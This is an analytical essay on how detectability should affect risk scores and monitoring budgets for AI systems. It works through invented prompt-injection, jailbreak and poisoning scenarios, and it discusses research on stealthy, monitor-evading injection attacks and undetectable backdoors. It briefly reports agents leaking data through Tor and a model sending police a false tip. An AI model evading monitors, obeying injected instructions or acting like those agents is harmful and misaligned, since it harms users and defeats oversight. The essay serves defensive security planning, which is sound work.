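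Google bases its AI bug bounty rewards on a flaw's severity and novelty, and pays up to $20,000 for rogue actions in its main products, according to *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025). McDade does not list stealth among the criteria. Prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but an attack like B might still qualify as a rogue action because of what the assistant does. If so, it would presumably earn the same reward whether or not the user could notice it.

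### Whether rewarding stealth helps attackers

Researchers tend to produce what earns prizes and publications, so rewarding stealth should lead to more stealthy attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed counting flagged attempts and, in the same paper, presented new attacks that reduced that count by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Lee and colleagues introduced the covert success rate and an attack designed to raise it. Neither example proves that prizes increase the total number of stealthy attacks, and the Arena had no comparison group without the concealment rule.

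Such rewards also skew the evidence teams use to rate detectability. If a competition counts only hidden attacks, its collection of successful attacks will make prompt injection look stealthier than it usually is. A team should base its rating on all the attacks that worked, including the obvious ones.

The more serious objection is that this research gives attackers methods they can use. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so a single leaked attack could expose many products.

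The argument for rewarding stealth in research is that defenders would otherwise learn about their blind spots from real attacks. They might not notice a stealthy attack for months, or ever. Criminals and spies also have their own reasons to develop such attacks, whether or not anyone offers a prize.

Which side is right depends on whether the research helps defenders more than attackers. Suppose a published technique doubles the number of successful thefts in Attack B from four to eight a year, but also helps the company notice them sooner. The company's expected loss would fall only if its time to detection dropped from 30 days to less than 10. The loss would rise from $160,000 to $200,000 if detection took 15 days, and fall to $104,000 if it took 3.

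Limiting who sees the attacks can improve this trade-off. The Arena's organisers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave the full data to the two government institutes and published only 95 attacks, which had all worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on no closed model. OpenAI requires participants in its biological bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes a less restrictive policy. Researchers must give Google time to fix a flaw before they publish, but Google doesn't try to control what they disclose afterwards.

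Given these limits, the case for rewarding stealth is fairly strong when a supplier can fix the flaw or improve the monitor. It is weaker for companies that run open-weight models themselves, because they may not receive the private data, and the 95 published attacks could be used against those that run Qwen. However, the Arena's organisers offer to test models on the full set of attacks on request, so such a company could measure its exposure without seeing the attacks.

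A company can also measure stealth through a bounty that doesn't reward it. Whenever a researcher reports a successful attack, the company can check whether its monitors had raised an alert before the report arrived. If they had flagged 6 of 20 reported attacks, the detection rate would be 30%. The rate for real attackers would probably be lower, since researchers who earn nothing for stealth have little reason to hide.

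## What a detection term does to monitoring budgets

Once a team has detectability ratings it trusts, the ratings start to influence how it spends money. A high risk score means that a risk is large, but it doesn't follow that spending will make the risk smaller. For a budget, the more useful figure is:

net benefit of a project = expected loss without it − expected loss with it − its cost

Suppose the only available improvement for Attack B, the theft by email, would cut detection time from 30 days to 29. With four thefts a year and a loss of $1,000 a day, this would save $4,000. B would still be the largest of the three risks, at $160,000 a year, but the project would be worth no more than $4,000.

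A detection term shifts money toward monitoring for the attacks that are hardest to notice. Some attacks are hard to notice because nobody is looking for them, and a cheap alert may be enough to catch them. Others stay hidden even when people look, such as the backdoors that Goldwasser and co-authors proved no efficient test of the model could reveal. Both kinds might get a 5 for difficulty of detection, although spending on monitoring would help only against the first.

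One reason to monitor for stealthy attacks is that a small increase in the chance of detection can shorten them by far more days than the same increase would shorten easily noticed attacks, provided that the monitoring works at all. If a company has a 1% chance of noticing an attack each day, raising the chance to 2% cuts the average duration from 100 days to 50. Raising a 5% chance to 6% cuts it only from 20 days to about 17.

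### Three projects at $30,000 each

Suppose the company can choose among three monitoring projects, each costing $30,000 a year. The table uses the same invented attack figures as before.

| Project | Loss before | Loss after | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop 80% of successful jailbreaks before they do harm, up from 50% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| B: halve the time to detection, from 30 days to 15 | $160,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
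| C: halve the time to detection, from 200 days to 100 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | −$5,000 |

B's project is clearly the best. But if the team multiplies its 1 to 5 ratings for likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection, A scores 20, B scores 36 and C scores 50. A team that followed this ranking and could afford only one project would spend $30,000 on C to save $25,000, and would give up B's net gain of $30,000. Multiplying only likelihood and impact correctly puts B first here, although neither score includes what the projects achieve.

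The case against C's project is weaker for a small company. C costs a million dollars when it succeeds, and halving the detection time would cut the loss to $500,000. A company that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one might reasonably pay an extra $5,000 a year, much as it would for insurance.

C's project is also worth more if the poisoned model does more damage each day. It saves five times the daily loss each year (0.05 successful attacks a year × 100 days), so it pays for itself at $6,000 a day and overtakes B's project at $12,000. At $15,000 a day it would save $75,000.

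C's total expected loss would then be $150,000, still below B's $160,000. The best project would target the smaller risk because late detection affects all of C's loss but only part of B's.

The multiplied score doesn't reflect the change, because C already has the highest impact rating and scores 50 whether the daily loss is $5,000 or $15,000. C therefore ranks first in both cases, although it should do so only at $15,000.

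### How MITRE's TARA ranks defences

TARA, MITRE's method for military systems, avoids part of this problem by ranking attacks and defences separately. Wynn and colleagues grade each countermeasure by what it does to each attack (neutralise it, limit it, detect it or help with recovery) and by how well it does so, from low to very high. They convert the grades to points, add them up, and rank countermeasures by:

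merit = utility ÷ cost

In one example, a countermeasure that is highly effective at neutralising two attacks gets 9 points for each, plus 5 for limiting a third moderately well, for a utility of 23. Merit is utility divided by cost, which is scored from 1 to 5, so a cost of 2 would give a merit of 11.5. The cost score covers development, integration and upkeep over the system's life. Including upkeep matters for monitoring because people have to keep reading the alerts.

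TARA's default points give more credit for neutralising and limiting attacks than for detecting them or recovering from them. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge this bias and let teams change it. If the three projects had equal costs and equal grades for effectiveness, the defaults would rank A's first, because it stops jailbreaks before they do harm while the other two only detect attacks. The multiplied risk score ranks C's project first, but the company would save the most with B's.

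TARA also has rules for choosing a set of countermeasures. One sample rule requires at least one highly effective countermeasure against each attack, or several weaker ones combined, and a detection measure wherever nothing can neutralise the attack. A stricter version requires detection for every attack. The sample rule seems a better way to give detection priority than a weight in the risk score, because it applies where the company cannot prevent the attack. However, it can be impossible to satisfy. In Wynn and colleagues' example, no combination of the available countermeasures met the rule for two of the eight attacks.

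One worked example gives detection zero weight when ranking attacks, yet two of the five countermeasures it recommends for a network switch are meant to detect attacks. One of the two is cryptographic checksums, which reveal whether someone has altered a file. A team can evidently spend money on detection without a detection term in its risk score.

In the 2014 account of the method, Wynn reduces the four effects to two. Preventative countermeasures act before or during the break-in, and mitigating ones limit the damage or help with recovery afterwards. In the example, a preventative effect scores 3 points and a mitigating one 2. A high-assurance system needs at least five countermeasures against each attack, including two of each type, and anything less is a "coverage gap". Wynn calls the two-way split a gross simplification, and it would allow a company to satisfy the high-assurance rule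 with three preventative measures, two backup systems and no monitoring.

### The burden of false alarms

The $30,000 price of a monitoring project may not include its largest cost, the staff time spent checking alerts. Suppose an AI assistant handles a million sessions, 10 of which are attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. The monitor produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

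If each alert takes ten minutes to check and an hour of staff time costs $60, checking them all costs about $10,000. A company with a million sessions a month would spend about $121,000 a year, four times the price of the project.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explained this problem for ordinary computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a small network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects ten records, so attacks account for 2 records in every 100,000. The table shows how many alarms would be real.

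| Share of attacks the monitor catches | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing three attacks in ten hardly changes how much staff can trust an alarm, but a hundredfold increase in false alarms makes the alarms nearly worthless. The assumed numbers are Axelsson's, but they fit Attack B well. If the email assistant handles a million sessions a year, 20 attempts give the same proportion of 2 in 100,000.

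Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before the share of real ones fell to 2%. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false.

False alarms also make detectability ratings too optimistic. If staff have time to check only 100 of the 1,009 alerts and pick them at random, they will find 0.9 attacks on average, or 9% of all attacks. An analyst who relied on the supplier's advertised 90% detection rate would still rate the attacks easy to detect. A monitor that caught only 70% of attacks but wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless sessions would produce 107 alerts, 7 of them real. With the same 100 checks, staff would find 6.5 attacks on average.

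A company usually can't improve both the detection rate and the false alarm rate by adjusting one monitor. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, notes that a more general pattern catches more variations of an attack but also more harmless activity. A filter for hidden instructions has this problem because many ordinary emails ask the reader to forward a file.

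Another option is to respond more slowly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all. Waiting is cheap for Attack C, which lasts 200 days and where an extra day costs $5,000. It would be useless for the jailbreak in Attack A, where the harm is instant.

### Monitoring AI agents in 2026

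The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, advises operators to monitor everything an AI agent does, including its tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. *Monitor*, part of the Australian government's requirements for its own agencies, makes it compulsory to monitor individual AI agents and whole systems continuously.

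The same guidance says this is difficult because agents can act faster than people can follow, and their logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The agent carries out each step under its own trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and detection takes longer. Attack B would probably look legitimate in the logs too. Storing more logs would do little to help the company detect it, but an alert for files going to a new address might help a lot.

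Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, divide the cost of monitoring into logging, real-time detection and human review. They cite Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers, which screen a model's output for violations of its rules, can add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. If A's project raised costs by the same proportion, its $30,000 price would imply that the company spends at most $150,000 a year running the model. A company that spends more would pay more for the project than the project saves, unless it also had more jailbreaks to stop.

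The time it takes to notice a misbehaving agent varies widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* reports that the UK AI Security Institute contained an incident within an hour after its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

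TechRadar also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm one, but neither delay is clearly a time to detection. The agents in these cases also weren't following an attacker's instructions, so the figures are only a rough guide to Attack B. Traffic through Tor is unusual enough to stand out, but a stolen file attached to an ordinary email might not stand out.

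Companies' confidence in their own detection is weaker evidence. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring tools. Nine in ten IT leaders surveyed said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes.

Tests are more informative. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of two simulated attacks it had run at the same time, one on a water utility and one on a government services organisation. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) describes the methods as nearly identical. The utility's security staff isolated the affected computers within minutes. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that the government services organisation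 never detected the breach and learned of it from CISA. According to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), that organisation had received alerts but largely let the attack continue.

The second organisation had therefore bought monitoring that raised alerts, but got almost no benefit from it. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) lists better filtering of alerts and fewer barriers between teams among CISA's lessons. Either change might have helped this organisation more than buying another tool.

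Good detection had limits too. CISA's testers eventually took full control of both networks. At the utility, they succeeded only after switching to a test that assumes the attacker is already inside, and the staff still intercepted some of their activity.

### Measuring detection coverage

Before paying for more monitoring, a company needs to know which attacks its current monitors would catch. Isles and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Enterprise Cybersecurity Measurement*, suggest listing the techniques that likely attackers use, marking which ones the company's defences cover, and then testing whether those defences work. They also suggest weighting techniques by priority, for example giving 12 points to a high-priority technique and 3 to a low-priority one.

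A company's detection coverage can look very different depending on whether it counts techniques or weights them by priority. Suppose it lists ten techniques, two of high priority and eight of low priority, for a total of 48 points. Its monitors are supposed to detect all eight low-priority techniques, which account for 24 points, but neither high-priority one. Its coverage is then 80% by number but only 50% by weight, and an executive who saw only the 80% would think the company had nearly finished. If tests show that the monitors actually detect six of the eight, coverage by weight falls to 37.5%.

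The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Measure Threat Informed Defense* scores a whole security programme instead. Knowledge of attackers counts for 35% of the total, defensive measures for 40% and testing for 25%. The centre says these weights reflect "best engineering judgment" and encourages organisations to change them. The total can help a company see which part of its programme it has neglected, but it can't replace a detectability rating for a particular attack. A company could raise its total by reading better reports about attackers without becoming more likely to notice Attack B.

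Counting the places a company monitors has a similar weakness. According to a TechRadar article by a security company executive, guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 names four layers to monitor: the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. The executive objects that this list omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. A company could monitor all four layers and still miss an email assistant using its normal permissions to send files to a stranger.

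The most direct measure of detectability for an AI system is the share of planted attacks that staff notice and act on within the time limit. Estimating that share well takes more tests than people might expect. If staff notice 6 of 20 planted emails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. A rise to 9 of 20 the next quarter would be weak evidence that a new monitor had helped, and a poor reason to lower the attack's risk score.

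### How scores and monitoring affect each other

Logs that nobody reads should lower a risk score very little, as in the OWASP Risk Rating. CISA's testers attacked a US federal agency and found that it didn't effectively collect, keep or analyse its logs (CISA, 2024).

Budget cuts can easily leave logs unread. Suppose $10,000 of B's project pays for storage and $20,000 pays for someone to review the logs. Cutting the reviewer would save two thirds of the cost but lose nearly all of the $60,000 benefit.

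A team should also redo its scores whenever monitoring changes, because each improvement changes the value of the next one. After B's project has cut the time to detection to 15 days, halving it again would save $30,000, just enough to cover the cost of a second project. A third halving would save only $15,000. A team using outdated figures would keep buying monitoring for B after the savings no longer covered the cost.

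Redoing the scores creates a different danger. Suppose B's project works and the team lowers B's difficulty of detection from 3 to 1. B's multiplied score falls from 36 to 12, below the jailbreak's 20. A manager looking for savings sees B at the bottom of the list and cancels its monitoring. The company saves $30,000 but loses $60,000, because thefts again go unnoticed for 30 days. At the next assessment, the team raises the score back to 36, and the company may buy the same monitoring again.

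To avoid this, the team can record the expected loss both with and without the monitor, which shows when a low score depends on the monitor and is therefore a reason to keep it. For B, the expected loss is $100,000 a year with the monitor and $160,000 without it. Cancelling would add $60,000 a year in expected losses, which the company can compare with the monitor's cost when the contract comes up for renewal.

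Halving Attack C's time to detection still leaves the poisoning unnoticed for 100 days, so the team might reasonably keep its difficulty rating at 5. Its score would then stay at 50, and it would rank first again the next year, even though another halving would save only $12,500. An attack can therefore take up the monitoring budget year after year because the spending barely changes its rating.

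Better monitoring can also make a risk appear to grow, because the company records more of the thefts that occur. An analyst who doesn't adjust the count for the share of thefts detected will raise the likelihood rating even though the company has become safer.

### When prevention or recovery is the better purchase

All three projects in the example are monitoring projects, but the best purchase may be a control that prevents theft. Suppose an employee must approve each file before the company's email assistant can send it to a new outside address, and that this stops 90% of thefts. The expected loss from Attack B falls from $160,000 to $16,000. This saves $144,000, more than twice as much as halving the time to detection would.

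Requiring human approval interrupts people, and busy employees may approve everything. The Australian Signals Directorate still recommends it for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including sending data out of the network. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Once the approval step is in place, halving the time to detection would save only $6,000 a year, because so few thefts would still succeed. The two savings overlap, so the company can't add $144,000 and $60,000. Adding up TARA's utility points has the same problem, because the total treats each countermeasure as if it worked alone. A team should therefore recalculate the benefit of the remaining projects after choosing each one.

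Recovery can help with an attack that nobody is likely to notice. If the company replaced the model in Attack C every 100 days with one retrained on a trusted copy of the data, a poisoning that began at a random time would last 50 days on average. The expected loss would fall from $50,000 to $12,500, even with no detection. This would save $37,500, compared with $25,000 for the monitoring project, so retraining would be the better choice if it cost no more than $30,000 a year. Retraining would fail if the attacker had also tampered with the trusted copy, so the company might do better to spend part of the money protecting the copy.

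The Australian Signals Directorate's general advice to organisations is to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and testing methods mature. It also suggests choosing safeguards for an agent's actions based on each action's likely impact, likelihood and reversibility. Detectability isn't on that list, which seems right for deciding what an agent may do without approval, since late detection can't reverse an action.
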